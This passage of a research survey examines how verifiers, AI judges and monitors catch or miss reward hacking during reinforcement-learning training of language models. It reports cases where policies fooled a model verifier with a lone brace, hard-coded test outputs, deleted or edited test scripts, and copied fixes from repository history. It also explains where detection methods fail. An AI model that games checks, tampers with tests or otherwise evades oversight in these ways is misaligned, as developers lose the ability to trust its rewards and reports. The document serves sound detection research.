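The string normaliser, the simplest method, scored highest partly because many rewrites changed only spacing or punctuation, which it removes. Those changes accounted for 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX setting. The scoring rule also helped, because the normaliser rejects every unreduced fraction, such as 12/36, but Xin did not count those rejections since such fractions are outside its stated scope. The SymPy checker was right about every rewrite it judged, but it crashed or otherwise returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. A training system that scores a missing verdict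 as zero would penalise a correct answer that no verifier had rejected.

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. For example, if the reference writes one half with the LaTeX command \frac and the answer uses \dfrac, which only prints the fraction larger, the LaTeX setting accepts the answer and the plain setting rejects it. Someone could therefore change many verdicts by altering one setting, without touching the answer key or the checker's code. Before interpreting a disagreement, an investigator should confirm that the checker ran with the settings the developer chose.

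Real policies do not produce these rewrites in the same proportions, however. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) scored about 200,000 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B with four rule configurations, different from the audit's four, that ranged from exact string matching to one that handles percentages, fractions and unordered sets. Switching from the strictest to the most flexible changed the sign of at least one advantage in only 0.83% of groups, and every other pair of configurations differed less. The policy mostly wrote clean, boxed answers on which all four agreed. The 49.9% shows how fragile checkers are, but it greatly overstates how often two of them would disagree on this policy's responses.

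### Errors that arrive in groups

The within-group error correlation of 0.53 mentioned in the previous section comes from the same study, which covered 24,998 groups of eight rollouts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.56. The usual survey-sampling formula converts the correlation into an effective number of independent observations:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

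Because verdicts on the same prompt are correlated, eight of them provide less information than two independent verdicts. The correlation was strongest for complicated answer forms, at 0.69 for square roots and 0.66 for intervals and tuples, and close to zero for answers with units in text. A partial run with a 7-billion-parameter model gave a higher overall correlation of 0.66.

Xin points out that shared difficulty could explain some of this correlation. If a checker rarely errs on easy prompts and often errs on hard ones, pooling easy and hard prompts makes errors look correlated even when they are independent within each prompt. The study does not separate this effect from that of shared answer forms. The distinction matters little when counting alarms, because eight disagreements on one prompt are still much weaker evidence than disagreements on eight prompts.

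Clustering also makes grouping disagreements by prompt a less reliable way to find an altered answer key. An altered key produces a cluster on its own prompt, but so does an honest checker that cannot parse intervals. The form of the answer could help distinguish the two. A parsing failure should recur on other prompts whose answers have the same form, while disagreements caused by an altered key should not, unless the supplier altered many keys of that form. None of the studies discussed here tests this.

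An investigator cannot assume the language model is right either. Xin had people label 5,556 of the responses and compared the labels with the rule checkers and with CompassVerifier-3B, a small model trained for verification. On small numbers, a numeric rule checker agreed with the labels 99.2% of the time and the model 97.9%. On miscellaneous symbolic expressions, the model agreed more often, at 96.0% against 94.9% for the rules. The comparison is rough because the model scored a smaller sample weighted towards disagreements. Xin also flags that two annotators agreed on all 200 responses they both labelled, which is unusual when some equivalences are open to argument.

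### Rules first, then a model

Developers often use a cascade to recover correct answers that the rule checker wrongly rejects. The rule checker scores every rollout, and a language model gives a second verdict only on the rejected ones. A rollout earns the reward if either verifier accepts it. Huang and colleagues built a cascade from the Hugging Face checker and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model they used without further training. They used the cascade to train Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, with eight rollouts per prompt.

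At its best checkpoint, the policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when the rules alone set the reward and 41.0% before training. The cascade added 25.7% to the training time, but the rule-only run still scored lower when given more compute.

Xu and colleagues' cascade adds only 6% to the training time. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer "True" or "False" without writing out any reasoning, and ran it when Prime Verifier rejected a response. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark Xu and colleagues assembled from problems whose answers are hard to verify. Accuracy rose by ten points on that benchmark and changed by about a point, up or down, on the other three. They had also chosen training problems known to produce false negatives,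 so a developer whose problems produce fewer of them should expect a smaller gain.

Consulting the model only on rejections makes sense if the aim is a more accurate reward, because the rules are almost always right when they accept and a weak model would introduce mistakes. On the DeepScaleR responses, the small DeepSeek model alone accepted 77% of correct answers, while the rules alone accepted 94% and the two together 97%. These figures imply that the model would have rejected about a fifth of the correct answers that the rules accepted. A similar calculation for xVerify-3B-Ia, a model trained specifically for verification, gives about 5%. If an investigator sent accepted rollouts to either model, all of these rejections would be false alarms.

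### When the policy learned to fool the model

Huang and colleagues next tried to improve the second verifier, the small DeepSeek model, by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. On responses that the rules had rejected, its average precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. They then put the fine-tuned model in the cascade and trained the same policy again.

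To check the reward, they sampled 1,000 training prompts at each checkpoint, had the policy answer them, and compared the cascade's reward with one based on GPT-4o's judgment. The two stayed close until around iteration 450. Then the cascade's reward surged, the GPT-4o-based reward later fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The best checkpoint reached only 55.6%, barely above the rule-only run. The same verifier also failed on Skywork-OR1, where the two rewards diverged at about step 400, and on the science questions, where they diverged after about 200 steps and the gap grew to roughly 0.2.

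The policy had found two kinds of answer that the verifier would accept, long strings of gibberish and single characters such as an opening brace. In one example, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy answered only "{". In its written reasoning, the verifier took the missing number from the reference answer in its prompt, treated "{" as the set {0.3}, and concluded that the two answers were equivalent.

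The original DeepSeek model did not produce this failure in training, although it also accepted a lone symbol in 23.6% of tests. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to discover the flaw. If so, a training run without the failure does not show that the verifier is safe with a stronger policy.

Replacing the fine-tuned model with xVerify-3B-Ia, a discriminative model that outputs a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, gave a much better result. The training reward never exceeded the oracle's by more than 0.0036 at the reported checkpoints, and the gap did not grow over 550 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose to 21.7%, with no late collapse. Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate, and they recommend discriminative verifiers for this role, though their training evidence comes from only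 one such model.

A small gap in average reward can also hide errors that cancel out. If the cascade is verifier 1 and the oracle is verifier 2, then

$$\text{average reward}_1 - \text{average reward}_2 = P(\text{pass-side}) - P(\text{fail-side})$$

A gap of 0.003 could mean 0.3% of rollouts on the pass side and none on the fail side, or 5% and 4.7%. The first case leaves little to investigate, but the second could include a sizeable hack. Publishing the two rates separately would require no extra checks, since computing the gap already requires both verdicts on each rollout.

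The oracle probably relied on the stored reference, as GPT-4o did when labelling. The oracle's agreement with xVerify-3B-Ia is good evidence that the policy did not exploit the verifier, but not that the reference was correct.

### One pattern of verdicts, two explanations

A repaired false negative and a hack look the same in the cascade's record. Suppose the reference answer is π/4, except in the last row, where someone has changed it to π/3.

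| Final answer | Rule checker | Model | Reward | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| π/4 | accepts | not consulted | 1 | correct |
| 45° | rejects | accepts | 1 | repaired false negative |
| { | rejects | accepts | 1 | hack of the model |
| π/6 | rejects | rejects | 0 | wrong |
| π/3, after the change | accepts | not consulted | 1 | corrupted key |

In both the second and third rows, the rule checker rejects the answer and the model verifier accepts it, a pattern we call an override. If the rules alone set the reward, an override would be a fail-side disagreement and could not contain a rewarded hack. In a cascade, the answer earns the reward, so the override becomes a pass-side disagreement between the cascade and its own rule checker. The earlier advice to read the pass side first therefore applies to overrides.

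Counting overrides, where the model verifier accepts an answer the rules rejected, is an inexpensive way to spot possible exploitation. A lone brace cannot match a numerical reference under sensible rules, so the surge near iteration 450 must have come almost entirely from overrides. A developer could have watched overrides rise as a share of all rewards without paying for GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues' static results suggest a normal level for that share. On DeepScaleR, the untrained DeepSeek model would produce four or five overrides per 100 correct answers, so overrides would account for about one reward in twenty. About 30% of these overrides would be wrong even before the policy had learned to exploit anything.

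That level doesn't carry over to other datasets. *StudyBench* (2026), which tests whether models can gain olympiad-level ability from textbooks, also checks answers by rules first and sends the rejections to a DeepSeek model. Out of 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B, the rules accepted 739, the DeepSeek model accepted another 1,753, and both rejected 4,228. The DeepSeek model's overrides made up 70% of all acceptances, even though Qwen3-8B had no chance to train against it. A developer would have to measure the normal override share on the dataset in use and look for sudden changes, because a slow rise could equally come from a policy that is improving and writing more varied answers.

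An investigator could sort the overrides by having at least two more judges check them. Xu and colleagues' audit similarly required two different models to accept a rejected response, and only one of the 200 cases the researchers read was wrong. But the model that wrote those responses had never trained against either judge. A policy under training might find an answer that several judges all wrongly accept, a problem covered in the later section on AI judges.

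### Wrong answers that the rules accept

The last row of the table is harder because the model never checks it. If a rule is too loose or a supplier has changed the answer key, a wrong answer passes the first stage and the cascade stops there, so a better model in the second stage would not help.

*StudyBench* shows how easy this gap is to miss. Its table of verdicts lists zero answers that the rules accept and the model rejects, but the paper states that this is an assumption, since the model never scored the 739 answers the rules accepted. The rules' reported precision of 100% follows from the same assumption. The benchmark sensibly offers only the rule stage as a training reward and keeps the model for evaluation, so a policy cannot learn to fool the model during training.

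Rule-based checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. Because of its tolerance, the SymPy checker in Xin's audit accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000. It rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller. A cascade would have accepted these wrong answers without sending them to the model. The tolerance was an ordinary design flaw, but a supplier who loosened it on purpose would produce the same pattern.

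A second rule checker could catch this fault with few false alarms. The string normaliser rejected all the off-by-one answers, at every size, and disagreed with the SymPy checker on only 0.4% of the equivalent rewrites that both programs could judge. Even two rule checkers can therefore be a useful pair if their designs differ, although they would still share the answer key.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies the same idea before training begins. It pairs deliberately faulty checkers with stricter versions and searches for responses that only the faulty one accepts. One faulty checker treats the first number in a response as the answer, so a response could open with the right number, conclude something else and still pass. Simple search methods reliably found such responses. This shows that the bugs can be exploited, but because the researchers planted them, it does not show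 that they are common in working checkers.

To catch faults that nobody has anticipated, the model has to check some of the rollouts that the rules accept. Gupta and Joshi describe a training method that estimates the false-negative rate by sending about 10% of the rules' rejections to a small verifier. A developer could also send it a random share of the acceptances. Any that the model rejected would be pass-side disagreements in the original sense, and with rules this precise, very few would come from ordinary errors in the rules. Most would be false alarms from the model, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

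Model verifiers have improved since Huang and colleagues' experiments. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, as an answer grader on 114 constructed answers to MATH problems. The model rejected none of the 48 correct answers and made one error, accepting an empty answer, which is uncomfortably similar to the lone brace. With only 48 correct answers, the actual false-rejection rate could still be as high as about 6%, and the test did not involve training a policy to fool the grader.

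*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained as verifiers with general language models on about 4,000 expert-level questions in mathematics and the sciences, with human labels. The trained verifiers were more accurate overall but missed valid variants of the reference answer. The general models recognised more of these variants but were more likely to accept wrong answers. As a check on accepted rollouts, the trained verifiers would therefore raise more false alarms, while the general models would miss more tampering.

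Exposing a corrupted key still takes a judge that solves the problem without seeing the key. In a cascade, such a judge would leave an odd trace, because conflicting answers to the same problem would both be rewarded. If the reference for the marbles problem is changed from 1/3 to 2/3, the rules accept 2/3 and send 1/3, 12/36 and 1/2 to the judge, which accepts the first two. Three of the four rollouts then get a reward of 1, including the one that answered 2/3. The correct answers have regained their reward, but the policy still learns to write 2/3.

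The developer could notice that the cascade has rewarded two different numbers for the same prompt. A program can check for this within each group of rollouts without using another model. It would also flag problems that have several correct answers, and it would miss a corrupted answer key whenever no rollout in the group reached the true answer.

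## Programming puzzles: visible tests, hidden tests, file checks and AI judges

Code gives an investigator more to check than a final answer does. The investigator can run the program on inputs the agent never saw, look for changes to the test files, or have an AI judge read the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) applied all three checks to the same runs, so it offers the most direct comparison of them.

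The benchmark has 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each one, a coding agent gets ten minutes in a folder that holds the problem statement, a solution file, a file of test cases and a script that runs the tests. The agent can read and change every file, so it can cheat by hard-coding expected outputs, writing a program that reads them from the test file, or changing the tests. Gabor and colleagues held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten per problem, and didn't tell the agents that these hidden tests existed.

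The study tested three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the agents was being trained during the tests, so the results show what each check detects but not how a policy trained against it would adapt. In the comparison below, the visible tests stand in for the verifier that sets the reward.

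### Nine disagreements in 435 runs

Nine of the problems have tests that reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement. Without them, 145 problems and 435 runs remain. Gabor and colleagues give percentages for each agent, which convert to these counts:

| | Passed all tests | Passed visible, failed hidden | Failed visible | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Legitimate attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 | 394 |
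| Heuristic solution | 3 | 3 | 25 | 31 |
| Reward hack | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Deleted test files | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 267 | 9 | 159 | 435 |

A heuristic solution works on many inputs without solving the problem in general. For example, one of Claude Code's programs used brute force on small inputs and returned 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking.

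The nine runs in the middle column are pass-side disagreements. Four were honest attempts, three of them too slow and one missing an edge case. Two were hard-coded and three were heuristic. The hidden tests correctly failed all nine programs, but only two failures are evidence of hacking, or five if heuristics count. The number of failed hidden tests is also a clue, since each honest program failed only one.

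The hidden tests did not expose the other three hacks, but none of those gained an undeserved reward. In two, Claude Code hard-coded a few cases and still failed the visible tests. In the third, Gemini changed the test script, although its program was correct. The hidden tests did miss three undeserved rewards, which went to heuristic programs from Claude Code that passed all the tests.

These counts are small enough for one run to matter. According to the paper's text, all three of Claude Code's hard-coding runs failed the visible tests, but in its table two failed and one passed. If the text is right, only one of the nine disagreements was a hack.

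Gabor and colleagues blame the missed heuristics on a poor spread of test cases. A random split can't fix this, because the hidden tests come from the same suite and omit the same kinds of input as the visible tests. No split of HumanEval's original tests would have caught the wrong-order program described earlier. A split also wouldn't expose a supplier who had altered expected outputs throughout the suite.

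### What agents do when the tests are wrong

The nine excluded problems give some idea of how agents respond to a faulty test suite. In one, the agent must find a pair of numbers that meets certain conditions. When the input is 1, the first number can be any positive number up to 10¹⁸, as long as the second is 1. The test accepts only (20250126, 1), so an agent can hardly pass without copying the answer.

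Agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 runs on these problems, compared with 4 of 435 on the others. Five of the nine hacks passed the visible tests but failed a hidden test, which no honest or heuristic program did. Of the other four, three passed every test and one failed the visible tests.

So hacks that cluster on one problem may mean that its tests are wrong. This could help expose a supplier's tampering, because an agent that can't pass honestly has more reason to hard-code answers. But the faults here were presumably accidental, and 27 runs are too few to show how reliable this signal is.

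### Checking the test files

Edit detection flagged six of the 435 runs, all by Gemini. In five, Gemini deleted test files after its program had passed. (The paper gives this count as six in one place, but its tables and appendix show five.) Gabor and colleagues attribute the deletions to training that taught the model to clean up its own test scripts. In the sixth run, Gemini edited the test script to fix what it treated as an error in input and output handling, and also removed the time limit. Gabor and colleagues count this run as reward hacking even though the final program passed under the original script.

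Every program that edit detection flagged therefore deserved its reward. Edit detection also missed all 13 hard-coding runs, including those on the faulty problems, because hard-coding doesn't change the test files. It is still worth running during training, since some policies have learned to overwrite their checkers. Investigators should check what changed and when, because deleting a file after the final test is harmless, unlike rewriting an assertion before it.

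A developer can also remove the incentive to edit the tests by scoring the submission somewhere the agent can't reach. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), each task has a scorer in the agent's workspace, where the agent can read and sometimes edit it. A separate evaluator in an isolated container recomputes the result on data the agent can't access. A gap between the two scores could mean that the agent edited the scorer or that its program fits only the visible data.

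### Judges that read the program

EvilGenie's judges received the problem statement and the final program, but not the test cases, and classified the program as a reward hack, a heuristic solution or a legitimate attempt. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 missed no hacks by Codex or Claude Code and raised one false alarm. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors.

These results rest on very few hacks. Gabor and colleagues report 12 among the 308 Codex and Claude Code runs, but their tables imply 11, with 7 on the faulty problems and 4 on problems with sound tests. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest judge, missed 4 hacks, apparently all of them. Even a judge that caught all 4 could still miss about half of such hacks in the long run, at the 95% confidence level. People also reviewed few of the runs that no detector had flagged, so a hack that got past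 every detector would probably be counted as legitimate.

On the faulty problems, GPT-5 missed two hacks and raised two false alarms. Both misses involved a problem with a test whose expected answer violates the problem statement. In one, the program had special logic to pass that test. Without seeing the test, a judge could easily take the logic for an honest mistake. In the false alarms, the programs calculated the right number and then printed it with whatever decimal precision each test required, which looks like hard-coding.

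Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests add very little to a good judge. In later runs with ten models, they dropped the hidden tests and used GPT-5 as the only judge. This is reasonable for contest problems, where the judge can read the whole program and recognise a heuristic that the tests accept, but it may not be for larger projects. They point out that *ImpossibleBench*, which gives agents tests that no honest program can pass, found judges much less reliable on real software repositories than on contest problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured a false-alarm rate of 4.6% on more complex tasks, compared with about 1% in EvilGenie. Hidden tests also cost less than a judge, so they could serve as a first filter, and comments in the code can't influence them as they can influence a judge.

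The definition of hacking also affects how often a judge disagrees with the tests. GPT-5 flagged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacks, but 25.3% when heuristics also counted as hacks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) examined a sample of judges' reasoning and found that they tended to dismiss degenerate programs as poor engineering, even when given a more explicit prompt. Gabor and colleagues also quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks prone to reward hacking, where hidden tests flagged 5% of runs and a classifier flagged 14%. Anthropic didn't define what the classifier counts as a hack, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from the definition.

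Some judges also see the hidden results. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three synthetic data-modelling tasks with a shortcut in the public test set. In one, the same entities (such as users or devices) appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up an entity's past values instead of predicting new ones. The held-out set contains only new entities, so the shortcut fails there. This hidden check is better than a random split because it removes the overlap that the shortcut depends on.

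Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs. On the task scored by accuracy, the median drop from public to held-out data was 25 percentage points in runs they called hacks and 0.5 points in the others. But the judges saw the held-out scores before deciding, so Prasad and colleagues treat the match between verdicts and score drops as a consistency check, not independent confirmation. Agreement between the judges didn't guarantee accuracy. A human annotator sided with them on 18 of 23 mostly difficult cases where they agreed.

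The held-out scores do help set a threshold. About 70% of the runs that the judges called honest also did slightly worse on the held-out data. Flagging every drop would flag most of these runs, so the threshold has to be based on the size of the drop, much as EvilGenie uses the number of failed hidden tests.

### How leaky ordinary tests are

Only 9 (about 3%) of the 276 EvilGenie programs that passed the visible tests failed a hidden one. This probably understates how often visible tests accept wrong programs, since each problem had at most ten hidden tests, all from the same suite. A separate, much larger suite gives a better estimate.

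*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) uses MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, an extended version that adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Before any training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and ran both sets of tests on them. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.30% failed the extra ones.

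This figure is the rate of pass-side disagreement among accepted programs. It is an error rate for the original tests only if the extra tests are right. To check this, Zhang examined all 2,821 such disagreements from a later training run and found that 1,342 of the programs (47.57%) were actually wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the disagreements cluster on certain tasks. Most of the rest failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs, unstated conventions or time limits.

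One task asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. The extra tests take their expected outputs from the dataset's reference solution, which has a bug and returns 0 for "Aaa" instead of 1. As a result, a correct program fails 48 of the task's 102 extra tests. This was an ordinary coding mistake, but it damaged the second verifier about as much as deliberate sabotage could have.

The 47.57% figure also depends on Zhang's judgement. It was 68.84% under the first written rules and fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. An earlier validation check failed because 6 of the 20 sampled programs that had been counted as wrong were not wrong. The same audit on two other small models gave 45.37% and 62.78%, so the evidence supports little more precision than "roughly half".

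AI judges could help separate real errors from false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read programs from the two other small models without running them and scored an AUC of about 0.9. AUC measures how reliably a judge rates a correct program above a wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell to 0.62 on programs it had written itself. Another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did no better on those programs, which suggests that a stronger model's errors are harder for any judge to spot. Zhang labels this part of the work exploratory, and it covers only two models on one benchmark.

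### What leaky tests did to training

Zhang then trained the small Qwen model with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks, using the original tests to set the reward in one arm and the extra tests in the other. The arms were otherwise identical, with five random seeds per arm and 400 training steps. Zhang had registered the main comparison in advance, along with a margin of 1.5 percentage points for meaningful harm.

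The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but the resulting models were almost equally good. On held-out tasks, the arm with the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The extra tests also scored these tasks, so their faults affect this comparison too, but those faults would presumably favour the arm trained with the extra tests.

GRPO's group comparison helps explain the small effect, since the update doesn't favour wrong programs over correct ones that also pass. Suspect programs receive all of the positive advantage only when every program that passes the original tests fails the extra ones, which happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass.

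The policy also did not learn to exploit the weak tests more often. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change within the noise. Zhang also sampled the untrained versions of all three models on the 11 tasks with the most persistent errors. On 9 of these tasks (7 if the samples are pooled differently), the same wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made.

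Disagreement was present from the start and stayed flat, whereas with the policy that learned to answer "{" in the mathematics experiments, it surged partway through training. On the task with the most false positives, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong differed from one another. A policy that had found a trick would be more likely to repeat it.

As with overrides in mathematics, growth in disagreement is therefore more suspicious than its level. Here, a developer can measure the normal level for each task before training. Zhang's initial sampling predicted where the errors would appear with a rank correlation of 0.80 across tasks. On the 77 tasks where it had found any leak, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. One extra check per program would have given the developer a baseline for each of those tasks.

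The result comes from small models, short tasks and brief training. Zhang found no growth in 800-step runs with the other two models either, although one of those tests was too weak to rule out a modest rise. The experiment doesn't cover larger policies that can inspect or edit their tests, which have more ways to gain reward.

### Larger software tasks, and tests that need testing

Longer tasks give a wrong program more ways to pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines whether a determined attacker can find such a program. The main audit uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches intended to be wrong but still pass the tests, and used the failures from one round to improve the next. After up to three rounds, the tests for 14 of 49 tasks had accepted at least one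 such patch. On R2E-Gym, a similar collection, the tests for 4 of 16 tasks accepted one after a single attempt.

The 14 in 49 (about 29%) is not comparable with Zhang's 15.30%, because it is the share of tasks where a capable model could find a gap in the tests when told to look, while Zhang measured how often an ordinary attempt gets through such a gap. The 49 tasks also came from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects. Rajan's stated criterion for a successful exploit is that the project's own tests pass, which seems to assume that a patch written to be wrong is wrong.

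Rajan also compared the pass rates of 134 public model submissions. Among tasks that people had rated equally difficult, the models passed the hackable ones 14.14 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval from 11.80 to 16.48. Weak tests that let wrong patches through would produce such a gap. But the interval is probably too narrow, because all 134 submissions faced the same 14 hackable and 35 other tasks. If those 14 happened to be easier in a way the ratings missed, every model would show the same gap, and adding models wouldn't correct it.

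To repair the weak tasks, Rajan had a language model write tests that would block the wrong patches. An AI judge read the new tests and rated 10 of 11 weak tasks as repaired. Rajan then ran 8 of the tests the judge had approved, and only one worked as intended. Six failed on the correct reference solution, and the last couldn't run in its test file. One of the six expected a Django function to turn HTML codes into characters, but the function does the reverse. The judge had reasoned about what each test would check but missed the errors in the tests themselves.

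Rajan then ran every new test against the reference solution before the judge saw the test. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed (61.9%). With this filter and repeated attempts, 9 of the 11 tasks ended with tests that the reference solution passed and the judge approved. Without the filter, most of the new tests would have rejected correct patches, and an investigator using them as a second verifier would have got many false alarms.

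Like the *Olmo 3* team's filter, this one can discard a good test if the reference solution it relies on has a bug, as in the capital-letters task. If a supplier planted the bug, the filter would remove the tests that could expose it. A developer could guard against this by running the discarded tests on several independently written solutions and having a person review any test that those solutions pass but the reference fails.

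## Qwen's coding agents: tests, a task-quality judge and a behaviour monitor

Rajan attacked finished software benchmarks from outside, but a laboratory that trains on such tasks can also watch what its own policy does to pass them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes doing this. The team trained coding agents on tasks drawn from real open-source projects, with tests setting the reward, and added two checks. Before training, an AI judge looks for faulty tasks by checking whether each task's tests match its instruction. During training, a monitor checks the commands and edits that led to each patch (the agent's set of code changes) for illegitimate ways of passing the tests.

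### Where the tests come from

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline that produced the tasks. The pipeline starts from a pull request, a developer's proposed change to a project on GitHub, and separates the fix from the accompanying tests. An AI building agent then sets up the project and writes a script that must return fail for the code before the fix and pass for the code after it.

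A script can meet that condition without testing anything, for instance by searching the source files for a line that the fix adds. Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model reject scripts that only match text. On a benchmark of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the two versions in 85.00% of cases. This check rejected about one in twelve of those scripts, lowering the success rate to 77.81%.

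This is the closest example of a corrupt supplier in Qwen's account, although the building agent was presumably taking a shortcut rather than attempting sabotage. The effect on training could be much the same, because a policy could earn its reward by including the expected line of code, whether or not the program worked.

### Checking the tests against the instruction

Even a genuine test can check the wrong thing. In one task that the Qwen Team reproduces, the whole instruction is "do-while loop", but the tests also require two operators the instruction never mentions. In another, the instruction is about a physics package that fails to import when an optional library is missing, but the tests check unrelated physics calculations. The tests in a third task require an output message with a typo, so a policy that spells the message correctly fails.

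A supplier could plant any of these faults deliberately. The judge might detect them because it compares the tests with the instruction, which does not change when someone alters the test file. However, the Qwen Team evaluated the judge only on faults that occurred naturally.

The judge is itself an agent. It can open the project's files and run commands, and in some versions it also sees the reference patch, which is the developers' own fix. It grades the instruction's clarity on a four-point scale and classifies the tests as consistent with the instruction, stricter than it or more lenient. The team ran the judge several times per task, took a majority vote, and compared the result with human labels. These are the figures for whether the tests match the instruction:

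| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen-Plus, 3 votes | 74.00% | 78.72% |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes | 73.47% | 76.60% |
| Qwen-Max, 5 votes | 72.73% | 85.11% |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes, with examples | 78.72% | 78.72% |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes, with examples and reference patch | 75.93% | 87.23% |

The metric's name suggests that a positive is a task whose tests match. If so, the last version of the judge keeps 87% of the well-matched tasks, but about a quarter of the tasks it approves have mismatched tests. The judge did better on instruction clarity, with precision of at least 95% and recall between 83% and 92%.

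The benchmark appears to be small. All the recall figures in the table are consistent with 47 well-matched tasks. If that is the number, the last version approved 41 of them along with 13 mismatched ones, and going from three votes to five recovered four good tasks but let in two more bad ones. Differences this small could be due to chance. Extra votes from one model also can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which describes another task collection, uses three different models and keeps a task only if all three rate its instruction adequate. That should catch more mistakes peculiar to one model, though it probably discards more good tasks.

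The reference patch helped the judge recognise good tests, but precision fell by almost three points compared with examples alone. This drop too could be due to chance. It would also fit Lee and colleagues' finding that judges defer to a reference, since a judge shown that a patch passes may be more likely to accept the tests as correct.

The published figures don't separate overly strict tests from overly lenient ones, which invite reward hacking. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) argues that reading the issue, the tests and the reference patch can expose only the overly strict tests. Qwen's judge has a category for lenient tests and could try out a wrong patch, but its prompt has no instruction to do so.

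Evidence from outside Alibaba suggests that coding agents miss many inadequate test suites. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested* (2026) used 165 Python tasks on which human annotators had agreed, 56 of which had inadequate tests. Judging by the published scores, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Luna found about 17 of the 56 and wrongly flagged about 5 of the other 109. A method that used lessons from earlier human annotations found about 52 and wrongly flagged about 23. Both used the same underlying model, so those lessons seem to matter more here than freedom to explore the project.

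The Qwen Team then filtered its tasks with the judge. Low-quality tasks were much more common among those the policy had never solved, so some tasks that looked hard were actually broken. Training on the filtered set improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but left results on the related SWE-bench Verified about the same. The team doesn't report whether filtering also reduced hacking. It might have, since the agents in EvilGenie hard-coded answers far more often when the tests were wrong.

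### What the policy did to pass

The monitor is meant to detect a kind of hack that even a better test suite couldn't catch. If an agent finds the original pull request online and copies the developers' fix, the patch is correct and passes any sound test, visible or hidden. A second verifier therefore has to examine the rest of the rollout to see how the agent got the patch.

The Qwen Team had already removed some opportunities to cheat. It deleted later commits from each project's history, because they could reveal the fix, and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then searched rollouts from the model Qwen-Turbo for seven suspicious behaviours. Of these rollouts, 59.99% passed the tests.

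| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Passed the tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Tampering with the test harness | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking up the fix externally | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.32% | 72.34% |
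| Tampering with the test oracle | 3.69% | 47.29% |

The test oracle is whatever defines a correct result, such as assertions and expected outputs. The harness is the setup around it, including test settings, time limits and the choice of which tests run.

These labels are broad, and the Qwen Team calls the behaviours "hacking-susceptible", not hacks. Its example of oracle tampering comes from Django, a Python web framework. The agent recalled an instruction not to modify the tests, then created a separate test file to reproduce the bug. The team counts this because a leftover file could affect the evaluation, but many engineers would also create such a file, so the 3.69% is not a measured rate of cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates cheating from susceptible behaviour by checking whether the rollout shows that a forbidden action produced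 the pass.

### Tampering that doesn't raise the reward

Retrieving the solution is associated with a higher pass rate, while both kinds of tampering are associated with a lower one. An investigator who looks for cheating among the highest rewards would therefore tend to miss the tampering.

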